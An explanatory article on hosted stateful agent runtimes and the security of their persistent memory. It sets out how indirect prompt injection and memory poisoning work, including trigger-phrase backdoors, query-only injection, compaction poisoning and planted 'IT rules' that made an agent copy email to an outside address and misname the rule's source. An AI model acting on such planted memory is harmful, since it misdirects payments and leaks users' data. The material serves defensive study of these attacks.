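# Stateful agent runtimes and the security of persistent memory in hosted language-model services

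## What is a stateful agent runtime, and what does it store?

A stateful agent runtime is a hosted service that runs an AI agent and keeps the agent's state on the provider's servers between steps and between sessions. Here, an AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, such as a database query or a program that sends email. The model outputs a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries out the request, and the result goes back to the model as text for its next step. Engineers call the software that runs this loop the harness. State is whatever the loop has to carry forward, such as the conversation so far, files, notes on earlier work, and permissions to act.

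A language model does not retain information between requests. It computes its output from the text in its context window, which is the text it can process at one time, and serving a request does not change its parameters. Any continuity between sessions comes from software that saves text and later puts it back in the context window. Customers used to write most of that software themselves. During 2025 and 2026, the large providers began to run it for them, so the providers now hold the saved text.

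### One support case through two interfaces

For example, a software company might use an agent for customer support. On Monday a customer, Maria, writes that the company has charged her twice. Company rules require a supervisor to approve refunds, and the supervisor answers on Wednesday. On Thursday Maria asks where her money is and adds that she wants replies by email, never by phone.

Suppose first that the company builds the agent on a stateless API, an interface in which each request is independent and the caller must resend all context. The company's application sends the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools and Maria's message. The model replies with a request to look up her account. The application does the lookup and sends a second request containing everything in the first plus the reply and the lookup result. The text grows this way at every step. Until Wednesday, the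 company's own database must hold the transcript, the ticket number, the pending refund and the token that gives access to the payment system. If a server crashes, the company's code must work out where to resume. On Thursday, the application loads the whole transcript and sends it again.

OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that it created the runtime because stateless APIs leave development teams to work out for themselves how to store state, invoke tools, handle errors and resume long tasks.

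In a stateful runtime the application does much less. With OpenAI's Agents API, for example, it creates a session, which is one bounded run of an agent with its own context window, and then needs to store little more than the session's identifier. OpenAI calls one cycle of work within a session a turn. When Maria writes on Thursday, the application sends only her new message to the same session. Because the session is idle, the message starts a new turn with the existing conversation already in place. If she had written while the agent was working, her message would have steered the current turn. When the agent needs something that only the company's code can supply, such as the supervisor's decision, the session reports a required action, and work continues once the code responds.

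The company's code still has to check that the refund went through, because a completed turn does not guarantee that every tool succeeded. Sessions also keep their original configuration. If the company corrects the refund rules in its saved agent on Tuesday, the change applies only to new sessions, and Maria's case continues under Monday's instructions.

Both versions of the case involve much the same information. With the stateless API, the company stores it in its own database, in a form it chose, whereas with the runtime the provider stores most of it and also decides when to summarise it and what to show the model.

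### The kinds of state and where they live

| Kind of state | What it holds | Where it lives |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Messages, tool calls and their results | The provider's session store |
| Compaction summaries | A shortened account of earlier work | The session, in place of the older text that the model would otherwise read |
| Long-term memory | Records that outlast a session | A separate store that later sessions read |
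| Files and sandbox | Documents, code, generated output | An isolated computer that the provider, a partner firm or the customer runs |
| Task progress | Pending approvals, checkpoints, schedules | The harness |
| Credentials and permissions | Access tokens, keys, the agent's identity | A vault and the cloud's access-control system |
| Prompt cache | Intermediate computation on text already processed | The machines that run the model |

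Compaction replaces the earlier part of a long task with a summary when the full text would not fit in the context window. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), the Agents API does this automatically as a session nears its limit, so developers need not write any compaction logic. If Maria's case ran long enough to be compacted and the summary left out her wish for email, later turns would go ahead without that information, even if the service still had her message on file.

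Files can also serve as memory, since an agent can write notes and read them days later. They may be stored separately from the rest of the agent's state. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* separates the harness, which owns the agent loop, approvals and run state, from the sandbox, where the agent reads and writes files and runs commands. A customer of the Agents API can keep the sandbox on its own infrastructure while OpenAI runs the harness. The customer then holds the files, but the session stays with OpenAI. OpenAI notes that a self-hosted sandbox does not make the service eligible for Zero Data Retention, its option for customers who want it to keep none of their content.

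Some runtimes store credentials, so a user's consent carries over from one use of an agent to the next. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (Preview) FAQs* describes a token vault. When a user first allows an agent to act for her in an outside service, the vault stores the tokens that the service issues, along with the agent's own credentials. The agent retrieves them whenever the user invokes it, and she sees a new request for permission only when her token expires. Anthropic's vaults hold credentials as environment variables, which are named values that a program can read while it runs. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* quotes a customer whose agent uses them to connect directly to company databases.

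Unlike the other stores, the prompt cache contains no record to consult. It holds only the results of computation (the KV cache), which let the service skip work when a later request begins with the same text. The service can discard it at any time, and the only effect is that later requests may be slower and cost more. Stateless interfaces use prompt caches as well. For example, Amazon (2026) advertised a 90% discount on cached input for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on Bedrock, its service for access to AI models. "Stateless" therefore describes what the caller can rely on, and a request may still leave traces on the provider's hardware for a while.

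### The memory cycle

Everything in Maria's case so far belonged to one session. If she returns in March with a different problem, the new session will begin with an empty conversation, and the agent won't know that she prefers email unless someone or something saved that preference in long-term memory.

Long-term memory works in a cycle. The service fetches records from the store and places them in the context window, the agent acts with those records in view, and a memory writer, the model or separate process that selects what to keep, updates the store. Let M_t be the content of the store after session t. Then

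M_t = U(M_{t-1}, session t)

where U is the update rule. U may add a record, alter one, delete one, or merge several into a new one, which is called consolidation. If the agent can read the store but nothing can write to it, U returns M_{t-1} unchanged. In Maria's case M_0 is empty, the January session adds "prefers email" to give M_1, and the March session reads M_1.

The session itself depends on the store, which the short formula hides. Let x_t be the new material that arrives during session t (messages, web pages, tool results), let R be the retrieval step and A the agent's run. Then session t = A(R(M_{t-1}), x_t), and substitution gives

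M_t = U(M_{t-1}, A(R(M_{t-1}), x_t))

The old store is the starting point for the update and also shapes the behaviour that the update summarises. After repeated updates, M_t depends on everything from x_1 to x_t except what an update dropped. A false record from the first session can therefore influence what the agent does in the tenth, and the writer may then treat that behaviour as new evidence for the record.

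In practice, U is often a language model following a prompt, so the same session can yield different records on different runs. Sessions can also overlap. AgentCore lets collaborating agents share a memory store, and two agents working at the same time may each read a version that the other is about to change.

Designers have settled on two kinds of memory writer. In one, the model writes during the session by calling a tool. Anthropic's managed agents work this way. The agent sees a memory store as a directory of files, and each write appears in the session's event stream as an ordinary tool call. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each memory has a path, and every change creates an immutable version. These versions provide part of an item's provenance, which is the record of where it came from and how it changed. They also allow rollback, which returns stored state to an earlier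 version.

The other kind of writer is a separate process that extracts what seems worth keeping from the conversation. In AgentCore Memory, a developer can choose ready-made extraction policies or write custom logic with their own model and prompt. The service then stores and consolidates the records and handles their vector embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let a search find records with a similar meaning. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a variant called dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews many past sessions together with the memory stores, looks for patterns and curates the memories. Dreaming can change the store while no session is running.

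The two designs fail in different ways. A model that writes memories in the middle of a task chooses what to store with access to everything in its context window, including whatever it has just read on a web page, and it puts most of its effort into the task. An extraction process can devote a whole prompt to deciding what to keep, but it works from a transcript after the fact and can store things without anyone in the conversation noticing. A service can use both, as Anthropic's does when a developer turns on dreaming.

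### The main hosted services in December 2026

OpenAI and AWS announced their Stateful Runtime Environment on 27 February 2026. OpenAI said it would carry a "working context" forward from step to step, made up of memory and history, tool and workflow state, environment use, and identity and permission boundaries. It named customer support across several systems as one use. The distinction between stateful and stateless was commercial as well as technical. VentureBeat reported at the time that OpenAI's stateless API would remain exclusive to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which meant that Amazon could host the stateful product but not the stateless API.

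That line lasted two months. Microsoft and OpenAI ended the exclusivity arrangement in April, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*, and a day later AWS presented the runtime under a new name, Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents. AWS dates the limited preview to 28 April in *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026). The service combines OpenAI's models with the harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. AWS says in *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* that the runtime handles inference, memory and skills (packaged instructions for particular kinds of work) and that each agent has its own AWS identity with defined permissions. On 1 December OpenAI (2026) described the service as available in public preview, so access has widened since April, but the service is not yet generally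 available, meaning offered as a finished product.

OpenAI also sells the Codex harness directly, through the Agents API used in Maria's case. The API entered public beta on 10 September 2026 and at launch offered data residency only in the United States.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's more general platform, and it supplies the default computing environment for Bedrock Managed Agents. It works with models from any provider, and developers can use its parts separately, including a runtime, memory, identity and a gateway to tools. In its 2025 preview, AWS promised a dedicated execution environment for each user interaction and support for tasks of up to eight hours. Developers at first brought their own agent loop, but since June 2026 AWS has offered the AgentCore Harness, which provides a loop that keeps state across turns, recovers from failures and includes a filesystem and memory across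 sessions. AWSInsider's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Adds Three New Layers of Agent Knowledge* reported that the harness was generally available, which puts it further along than the services built on OpenAI's harness.

Anthropic's counterpart is Claude Managed Agents. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* listed the service as a beta and described sessions as stateful resources whose transcripts persist until the customer deletes them. Memory was in public beta, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, and dreaming was a research preview. On 2 December 2026 Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* announced a preview of Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which AWS operates. In this version, Bedrock runs the agent and stores its memory and session history, while the agent's tools and the code it runs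 stay in the customer's AWS account, according to the Czech trade publication Computertrends in *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků*.

Google and Microsoft built similar services that extract memories from conversations. In 2025, Google added Memory Bank to Agent Engine, part of its Vertex AI cloud platform. Memory Bank uses a Gemini model to extract memories from stored sessions and saves them under a scope, such as a user's identifier. In November 2025, Microsoft released a preview of a memory feature for its Foundry Agent Service. This feature also extracts records from conversations and consolidates them.

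Consumer assistants run the same cycle for a single person. By April 2025 ChatGPT had a list of saved memories, which the model adds to during a chat and the user can inspect, and a separate feature that draws on past conversations. Google's Gemini app began personalising its answers from past chats in August 2025. Anthropic added memory to Claude's business plans that September, as a summary of earlier chats with a separate summary for each project.

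### Tenants, namespaces and injected instructions

A tenant is a customer whose data must stay separate from other customers' data on shared infrastructure. The software company that runs Maria's support agent is one of its cloud provider's thousands of tenants. A user like Maria usually has no account with the provider. Her records sit in the company's own storage with those of its thousands of other users. The provider therefore has to keep the companies' data apart, and the company has to keep its users' data apart.

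Memory services use namespaces to separate records within a company. A namespace is a label that marks whose records a stored memory belongs to. The company's application might store Maria's memories under her customer number and retrieve them by that label whenever she sends a message. AWS presents namespaces as a means of both isolation and sharing. Memories about Maria should stay under her own label, while notes on how to fix a common billing error belong under one that every session can read.

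An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content that an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or an attachment to a support ticket. The attacker places the instructions where the agent will read them while doing a task for someone else. This can work because the model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched document together in one context window, and has no reliable way to treat the document purely as information.

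In a stateless exchange, injected text stops affecting the model once the application stops sending it. A memory writer can prolong the effect by storing the text. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or hostile content that affects later sessions, and researchers can measure each stage of the process separately. The write rate is the share of attempts in which the writer stores the planted content. The retrieval rate is the share of stored items that a later session reads back, and the use rate is the share of those that then change the agent's behaviour. Each rate counts only cases in which the previous stage succeeded, so multiplying the three gives the share of attempts that change the agent's behaviour. For example, if the rates were 80%, 50% and 50%, one attempt in five would do so. Later-task reach is the share of all tasks after the planting in which the agent does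 what the attacker wanted. It can be tiny even when all three rates are high, if the planted record is relevant to only one rare kind of request.

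## How does keeping state on the provider's side change the security problem?

The argument that an agent is safe can be short if the agent keeps nothing between sessions. The version in *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, is roughly that the agent behaves well if the current prompt is clean and its tool calls are authorised. A reviewer has to check only what enters one session and what the agent may do there, because the next session starts from nothing. The argument covers only the attacker's influence over the agent, not lasting effects elsewhere, such as a payment the agent made under that influence.

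### Why the single-session argument fails

Practical security rules rely on the same reasoning. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent to work unsupervised only if, within a session, it has at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a human who approves its actions, or start a new session, which Meta equates with a fresh context window.

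With long-term memory, a new session may not start with an empty context window. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's web page on Monday and saves a note about it. On Tuesday, it loads the note, opens the customer database and sends an email. Monday's session does not have all three properties, and Tuesday's does only if the reviewer counts the note as untrustworthy input. Meta's guidance allows this reading, since one of its examples filters everything in the context window by author. That filter works only if the note still has a record of its source.

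The argument fails because it checks x_t, the new material in session t, but treats R(M_{t-1}), the retrieved records, as empty. A reviewer would also have to show that the store is clean. The natural method is induction, which means showing that M_0 is clean and that no session turns a clean store into a dirty one. The second step must hold even for sessions in which the agent reads hostile email, so the update rule U would need to detect every injected instruction and false claim. Meta calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness of all language models. Checking records one at a time may not be enough either. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, warn that a cluster of slightly biased memories may shift an agent's behaviour before any single entry sets off a safety classifier.

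Stored state also undermines the premise about authorised tools. Ding and colleagues give two examples: a cached credential that works long after the user meant it to lapse, and a procedure that the agent learned from one success and repeats where it no longer fits. In both cases, what the agent may do now depends on past events that a check of the current prompt would not reveal.

Even software that tracks the flow of data can fail to trace it from one session to the next. In a test case from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), one session ended by saving a financial forecast to memory, and a later session retrieved the forecast and copied it into a report. Each step looked legitimate. FIDES, a tool that labels data and follows the labels through a run, could not link the report to its source because the labels were lost when the first session ended.

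### One email and twelve invoices

Suppose a small manufacturer's agent pays a packaging supplier £4,000 each month. In January, an email that appears to come from the supplier falsely says that the supplier now prefers payment into a different bank account, and the agent believes it.

Without long-term memory, the January payment still goes to the wrong account and the company loses £4,000, but the February payment goes to the right one. The February session has no record of the email, so it takes the account number from the company's supplier file, which is still correct.

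With long-term memory, the memory writer may save the claim as the supplier's preference. When a genuine invoice arrives in February, the agent retrieves the preference and makes the payment. The session passes both parts of the single-session argument because the invoice is genuine and the payment tool is authorised, but the money still goes to the wrong account. If this continues all year, the company loses £48,000. By summer, the transcripts also contain several apparently successful payments to that account, which a consolidation process could treat as confirmation.

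The stages of poisoning rarely all succeed, so the average loss is smaller. The previous section's illustrative rates are 0.8 for write, 0.5 for retrieval and 0.5 for use. The write happens once, but retrieval and use must succeed again for each of the eleven later payments. On average, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 11 = 2.2 further payments are misdirected, which adds £8,800 to January's loss.

The attacker does not need January's payment. An agent that only sorts mail and has no payment tool could store the false preference, and another agent that reads the same memory could act on it weeks later. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) explains that planted content need not work on arrival, as long as the agent stores it and later retrieves it. The delay also helps defenders, who can intervene when the agent writes the record or when it reads it back.

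*ZoneClaw* (2026) demonstrates this pattern with a working agent. A user asked an undefended computer-use agent to catch up on six unread messages and update its memory. Three messages contained harmless facts, and another, purportedly from the IT department, described a rule for copying all outgoing email to an outside address. The agent stored the rule at the same level as the facts. In a new session, it applied the rule when emailing a colleague and sent the outside address a copy containing all three facts. The agent also named the wrong file as the source of the rule, so a user who asked why would have looked in the wrong place. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a similar case in which an agent stores a web page's claim that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, then skips it in every later session.

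### Five invariants for stored state

If nobody can keep every false record out of the store, safety depends on limiting what such a record can do once it is there. Ding and colleagues propose five invariants, properties that every operation on the store should preserve. An agent that resets after each task satisfies all five automatically because it has no stored records.

| Invariant | What it requires | An example of its violation |
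|---|---|---|
| Authority monotonicity | A record may influence an action only under a current, unrevoked permission, which may narrow over time but never silently widen | A supervisor waives approval for one urgent payment, and the agent skips approval for that supplier from then on |
| Scope non-expansion | No operation may silently widen the set of users, tasks or tools for which a record is valid | Consolidation turns one supplier's request for early payment into a rule for all suppliers |
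| Deletion propagation | Deleting a record must also remove it from summaries, embeddings, cached prompts and anything else derived from it | The company deletes the false bank details, but the agent finds them again in a monthly summary |
| Provenance preservation | Consolidation may shorten a record but must keep enough of its history to verify, attribute and revise it | A rewritten note gives the new account number and omits that it came from an unsolicited email |
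| Rollback traceability | Every action must carry a link to the records that justified it | The company finds the false record in June and cannot tell which payments relied on it |

To check these properties, a service has to store more than the text of a memory. Ding and colleagues model each record as eight fields: content, authority, scope, rules for revision, provenance, links to later actions, type (for example evidence, preference or executable commitment) and time. They report that most memory systems represent only the content explicitly.

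Even the original write often lacks authorisation. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created silently, without the user's authorisation. Research has also paid little attention to these problems. Of the 435 works in their collection, Ding and colleagues count 72 that deal with authority and 27 that offer any form of rollback. They describe the collection as a scoped map, not a complete census, so the counts indicate a skew in the literature but are weak evidence of how many products have these features.

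Lin and colleagues arrive at a similar list by a different route. They require authorised writes, visible provenance, retrieval limited to people entitled to see a record, the ability to restore earlier states, and verified forgetting. The main difference is that their rule checks permission when a record is written, whereas authority monotonicity also checks it when the agent acts. In the invoice case, a company might reasonably allow its agent to record what suppliers write, so the false preference would pass the check at writing. It would fail the check at action because nobody with authority over payments approved the new account. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for a separate check before a stored value guides an action.

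The invariants do not guarantee that a record is true. If the finance manager types the wrong account number, the record has a proper source, scope and authority, but the payments still go to the wrong account. Traceability would at least let the company list the payments to recover. Permission checks on tools have a related limit. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that ordinary software outside the model must decide which actions may run, because the model has no unforgeable sign of where each piece of its input came from. They concede that such software cannot prevent harm from actions that the policy permits. A policy that permits "pay this supplier" without fixing the account would allow the payment to the wrong account.

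### Who can cause harm

An outsider needs very little access to attack an agent's memory. The typical attacker in Ding and colleagues' model controls only some content that the agent will read, not the language model or the memory store. The supplier's impostor is one example. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated another on Amazon Bedrock Agents. It used a web page that changed how the service summarised a session, so that the page's instructions ended up in the agent's memory.

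The provider's other customers normally cannot reach the manufacturer's records. With a stateless API, an isolation failure can expose data that is passing through the service or that the provider has retained. With a stateful runtime, the same failure could also expose months of history, memories and files, or let one customer write to another's store.

Within one company, users of a shared agent can harm each other without breaking in. Bhattarai and Vu imagine a research group whose agent learns one member's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and saves them in a shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals unpublished work. A user could also plant a false record in the playbook.

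A compromised component can be a tool, a connector to another service or the memory writer itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, points out that tools return their output directly into the model's context, so a compromised tool can inject instructions as well as run hostile code. A compromised memory writer would be worse for stored state, because it could alter records from trustworthy sources.

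Someone with access at the provider, such as a dishonest employee or an intruder with an employee's credentials, can change the records directly. The threat model in *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable conversation transcripts, includes a server that forges, deletes or alters user inputs, model outputs and past account states. It also includes a dishonest user who fabricates context to blame the provider for an error, so providers also have a reason to want reliable records.

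Finally, harm can occur without an attacker. A model may store a mistaken inference or an overstated version of what a user said, which later sessions then build on. AWS's guidance on agent memory is meant to contain hallucinations that spread between sessions, among other problems. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an agent can act on such an error long after its original source is gone.

### Provider-held and customer-held state

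Most of these risks exist wherever the memory is kept. The false email could enter a database on the manufacturer's own server just as easily. Moving the memory to the provider changes who can tamper with, monitor and repair it, and some of those changes favour the customer.

The best-documented benefit of keeping state on the provider's side is that it protects the integrity of the conversation. When the client sends the history with each request, it can include earlier turns that never took place. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) reports that services which keep the history on their own servers are not vulnerable to this. In *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), Kaya, Landerer and colleagues examined 17 chatbot plugins on more than 10,000 public websites. Eight plugins, used by 8,000 of the sites, kept the history in the visitor's browser and did not check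 it when it came back. By forging the history, including system messages, a visitor could make unintended behaviour three to eight times as likely.

The websites could have prevented this by storing the history on their own servers, as some of the other plugins did, or by signing it so that changes would show. Part of the advantage of provider-held state is therefore that customers don't have to build such protection themselves. They would also struggle to choose a method, because *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) reports that no published test had compared protections for conversation history under identical conditions. Provider-held state also helps when the customer is the one trying to mislead the model, since customers could alter a history stored on their own servers.

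A provider can also see patterns that no single session reveals. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a system that split hacking exercises into innocent-looking pieces and gave each piece to an agent with its own context, as if under separate accounts. A standard monitor, which judges one context at a time, caught almost all attempts that stayed in one context but, at modest false-alarm rates, only about 20% of the split ones. Their alternative monitor grouped similar requests from different accounts and passed a group to a language model once enough suspicion had built up. It detected the split attacks about 30% earlier and added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

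Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated traffic with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. A large provider would have a far higher proportion of harmless traffic. The monitor depends on records of suspicious requests, not on agents' memories, so the provider of a stateless API could also run it if its retention rules allowed. A stateful runtime makes the monitor easier to run by linking the steps of each task.

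Central operation speeds up repairs because one fix can reach every customer of a provider that runs the harness. By contrast, after Kaya and colleagues reported their findings, the maker of the most widely used plugin fixed its critical flaws, but many other plugins remained vulnerable. A provider can also give all customers the same rules for separating namespaces, validating writes and monitoring access. AWS places memory without these protections at the lowest level of its maturity scale. But if a defect let false records into the store, they remain after the defect is fixed until someone finds them. A faulty update can also reach all customers at once.

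Concentrating state with the provider also makes the provider a more valuable target. A runtime may hold the conversations, memories, files and access tokens of thousands of companies. Customers cannot always opt out of this storage, for example under OpenAI's terms for self-hosted sandboxes. If customers hold their own state, an intruder has to break into companies one by one, although many of them will be easier to break into than a large cloud provider.

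Customers also lose the ability to inspect the store directly. With its own database, the manufacturer can search every row for the false account number, compare the rows with last month's backup and run any detector it likes. In a hosted runtime it can do only what the provider's interface allows. Some interfaces allow a lot, such as viewing the version history of Anthropic's memory stores, but Ding and colleagues found in a pilot that current memory tools leave out several of the fields needed to check their invariants. The customer also gets its information from the provider, which is the party it may need to check. *VCT* raises this problem for exported transcripts. If the server produces the export, it can omit or reorder messages, and a recipient who has only the export cannot tell.

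## How does planted content enter an agent's memory and act later?

The false bank details in the manufacturer's case had to be written to memory, retrieved and used before they could misdirect the February payment. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) treat these stages as separate conditions, since the attack fails if any one of them fails.

### Write, retrieve, use

At the write stage, the store must end up with a record that carries the attacker's meaning, though the wording may differ. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares the store before and after a poisoned session and counts exact copies, rewritten versions and fragments as stored. At the retrieval stage, the service must place the record in the context window of a later session, where space is limited and the service may choose other memories instead. At the use stage, the agent's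 answer or action must move towards what the attacker wanted. The agent may instead ignore the record or give more weight to other evidence.

For one planted item and one later request, the end-to-end rate is the product of the three rates defined earlier:

P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieve | write) × P(use | write and retrieve)

where the vertical bar means "given".

Each stage's rate must be measured on the memories that passed the previous stage, or the product of the rates can be wrong. Suppose an attacker plants equal numbers of blunt commands and plausible facts. The memory writer stores 90% of the commands, and the agent obeys 10% of those stored. The writer stores 10% of the facts, and the agent follows 90% of those stored. If the service retrieves everything it stored, the end-to-end rate is 9% for both kinds. But if researchers measured storage on the whole mixture, then measured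 use with a store containing equal numbers of both kinds, they would find 50% at each stage and a product of 25%. Pulipaka and colleagues had a good reason to measure each stage on its own, because one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stored too few of the planted memories to give useful numbers for the later stages. They calculate combined rates separately.

The stages can also interfere with each other. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that wording designed to match later requests made planted content about 12 percentage points less likely to enter the store. The memory writer then removed some of the matching words when it reworded the content, which lowered retrieval by about 15 points.

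A stored record has more than one chance to misdirect a payment. With the illustrative rates used earlier, each later payment has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of being misdirected once the record is in the store. Over eleven payments, the chance that at least one is misdirected is 1 − 0.75¹¹, or about 96%. Multiplying by the write rate of 0.8 gives 77%, compared with 20% for a single later payment. This calculation treats the payments as independent, but payments involving the same record and the same kind of invoice will tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure is lower.

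### Routes into the store

The routes differ in how much access the attacker needs. With less access, the attacker depends more on the agent to do the work.

Early research assumed direct access to the stored records. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) let the attacker add a few records to an agent's memory or knowledge base, so the attack could not fail at the write stage. Each record was a worked example that paired a request with a harmful action and contained a trigger phrase. When a later request included the phrase, the similarity search returned the planted examples and the agent imitated them. Without the trigger, the agent behaved normally. Chen and colleagues defended the assumption by pointing to memory hosted by third parties and to sources such as Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. In a hosted runtime with a private store, a dishonest insider or a compromised component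 is more likely to have this access than a stranger. The attacker also needs the trigger to appear in someone else's request.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA that does not need direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the answers. The agent saves past questions with its reasoning and uses them as examples for similar questions later. The attacker's questions lead a medical agent to reason that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number, and the agent saves that reasoning. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the saved example, repeats the reasoning and looks up the wrong person's prescription. The attack requires that users share one memory bank or that the attacker take over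 a victim's account.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemPoison* that shared memory is becoming common because companies put one assistant in a team chat and let it learn from everyone there. Any member, or anyone who takes over a member's account, can then add to what the assistant stores for the other members.

The third route requires no contact with the agent. The attacker publishes or sends content and waits for the agent to read it during someone else's task. In an example from Zang and colleagues, a documentation page falsely names a server as the official source for a software package. An agent saves the claim as an installation note and later recommends the server when a user asks it to deploy the package. Planted content can also arrive in tool results. *MemoryDojo* adds planted text to a single tool result and then runs ordinary tasks without further interference. The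 attacker on this route cannot see whether the agent stored anything, whereas MINJA's attacker can read the answers and try again. Keeping users' memories separate does not prevent this attack, because the victim's own agent reads the content and writes it to memory.

### Four write channels and six attack classes

Content that an agent only reads can reach its memory store in several ways. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, the June 2026 study that introduced the benchmark MPBench, distinguishes four write channels by what starts the write and what decides its content. It sorts attacks into six classes, which exclude attacks through direct access or shared memory, such as AgentPoison and MINJA.

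| Write channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | Attack classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The text itself | Explicit command insertion; conditional command insertion |
| Standing policy in the system prompt | Incoming content that seems worth keeping | The model's judgement | Policy-conformant fact injection; false precedent insertion |
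| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model's summary | Salience-driven compaction poisoning |
| Experience turned into a procedure | A finished task, a recovery from an error or a user's correction | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable | Skill-procedure insertion |

In explicit command insertion, outside content contains a hidden instruction to write to memory, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. In conditional command insertion, the instruction tells the agent to write to memory when the user gives an ordinary reply, such as agreement, so the write seems to follow from what the user said.

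Policy-conformant fact injection uses a false statement that looks useful and contains no command. Many agents have a standing instruction to save relevant or important information, and the statement satisfies it. The supplier's email is an example, because a company would want its agent to note a change of bank account. False precedent insertion imitates the agent's records of past work by describing a successful task that never took place. The agent stores the description as experience and copies the procedure.

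Salience-driven compaction poisoning relies on repetition, because the summariser tends to treat a claim that appears in several places as important and keep it. The length of outside content also affects when compaction happens, so an attacker has some influence over what is in the context window at that moment. Skill-procedure insertion adds a harmful step to a task that the agent later saves as a reusable skill.

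MPBench calls the two command classes and compaction poisoning strong-signal attacks, because the incoming text contains a pattern that a detector can find, such as a command or repetition. The other three are weak-signal attacks, in which the text resembles legitimate content.

### Why the memory writer is the weak point

A memory writer usually selects, shortens and rephrases what it reads, and each step can remove information that a later reader would need to judge the record.

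In the manufacturer's case, the email contains a claim by an unknown sender. The first note might record that the supplier prefers the new account without mentioning the sender. A later consolidation might turn the note into a rule for paying that supplier, with no sign that it began as someone's claim. The record then looks like a decision by the finance department. Similarly, a web page's claim about a user can become "the user prefers", although the user never expressed a view. In the February session, even a very capable model cannot recover the missing source from the text of the record.

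*MemHarmBench* (2026) gives an example in which the result looks normal. An imported note contained an instruction to use a different company in future expense summaries, and the agent saved this as a default rule. When the user later asked for a summary, the agent produced one that was complete but named the wrong recipient. The note had no authority to set a rule, but the agent treated its instruction as one after storing it.

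Several weaknesses identified with MPBench combine to let planted content into memory. The model has trouble telling which source a statement came from, the policy for saving memories is vague, the compaction prompt usually doesn't separate trusted from untrusted sources, and typically nothing checks the result before it is stored. Lin and colleagues add that condensing a planted entry into a general lesson can make it rank higher in retrieval and seem more authoritative. They also cite tests in which notes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had, with no attacker involved.

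Pulipaka and colleagues point out that when a separate process writes an agent's memory, it runs after the agent has taken in the hostile content, so a defence cannot intervene as the agent reads. Even so, for all six models they tested, these external writers stored planted memories less often than models that wrote through a tool.

Rewriting text before storing it also gives some protection. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for assuming that the service stores text as given, when many services discard unimportant passages and split unrelated ones into separate records. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Zombie Agents* that agents obeyed planted commands much less often when they condensed their history into reflections than when they kept it verbatim, though the attacks still sometimes worked. Such processing favours planted text that reads as one coherent and relevant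 fact, which a human reviewer would also find hardest to spot.

The success of an attack depends on retrieval and use as well as on the writer, the component that writes memory. In *MemoryDojo*, four of five open-source memory systems stored nearly every planted item, and most attempts failed later, at retrieval or use. A model can also stop an attack at the writing stage, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it refused many of the writes in *Hidden in Memory*. The writer is still the weak point because it is the last component to receive the claim together with its source.

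### Why closeness in topic matters

Many memory services retrieve records whose embeddings are similar to that of the current request. Such a service therefore tends to retrieve a record about a supplier's bank account when an invoice arrives, but not when someone asks about holiday dates. Pulipaka and colleagues tested planted memories against related and unrelated requests. A separate model that chose which memories to load picked the planted one in at least 90% of the related cases and fewer than 20% of the unrelated ones.

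The agents also followed a planted record much more often when the request was related to it, even among cases where the record was already in the context window. Pulipaka and colleagues explain this as contextual assimilation. A record that resembles a preference, a constraint or a workflow step fits into the task, so the model can act on it and still appear to do what the user asked, while an unrelated record looks out of place and is easier to ignore.

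*MemoryDojo* supports this with tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat that shared one memory. Agents sometimes followed planted text in kinds of task it did not target, though less often than in the kind it did. This drop came more from how agents used the retrieved text than from whether they retrieved it.

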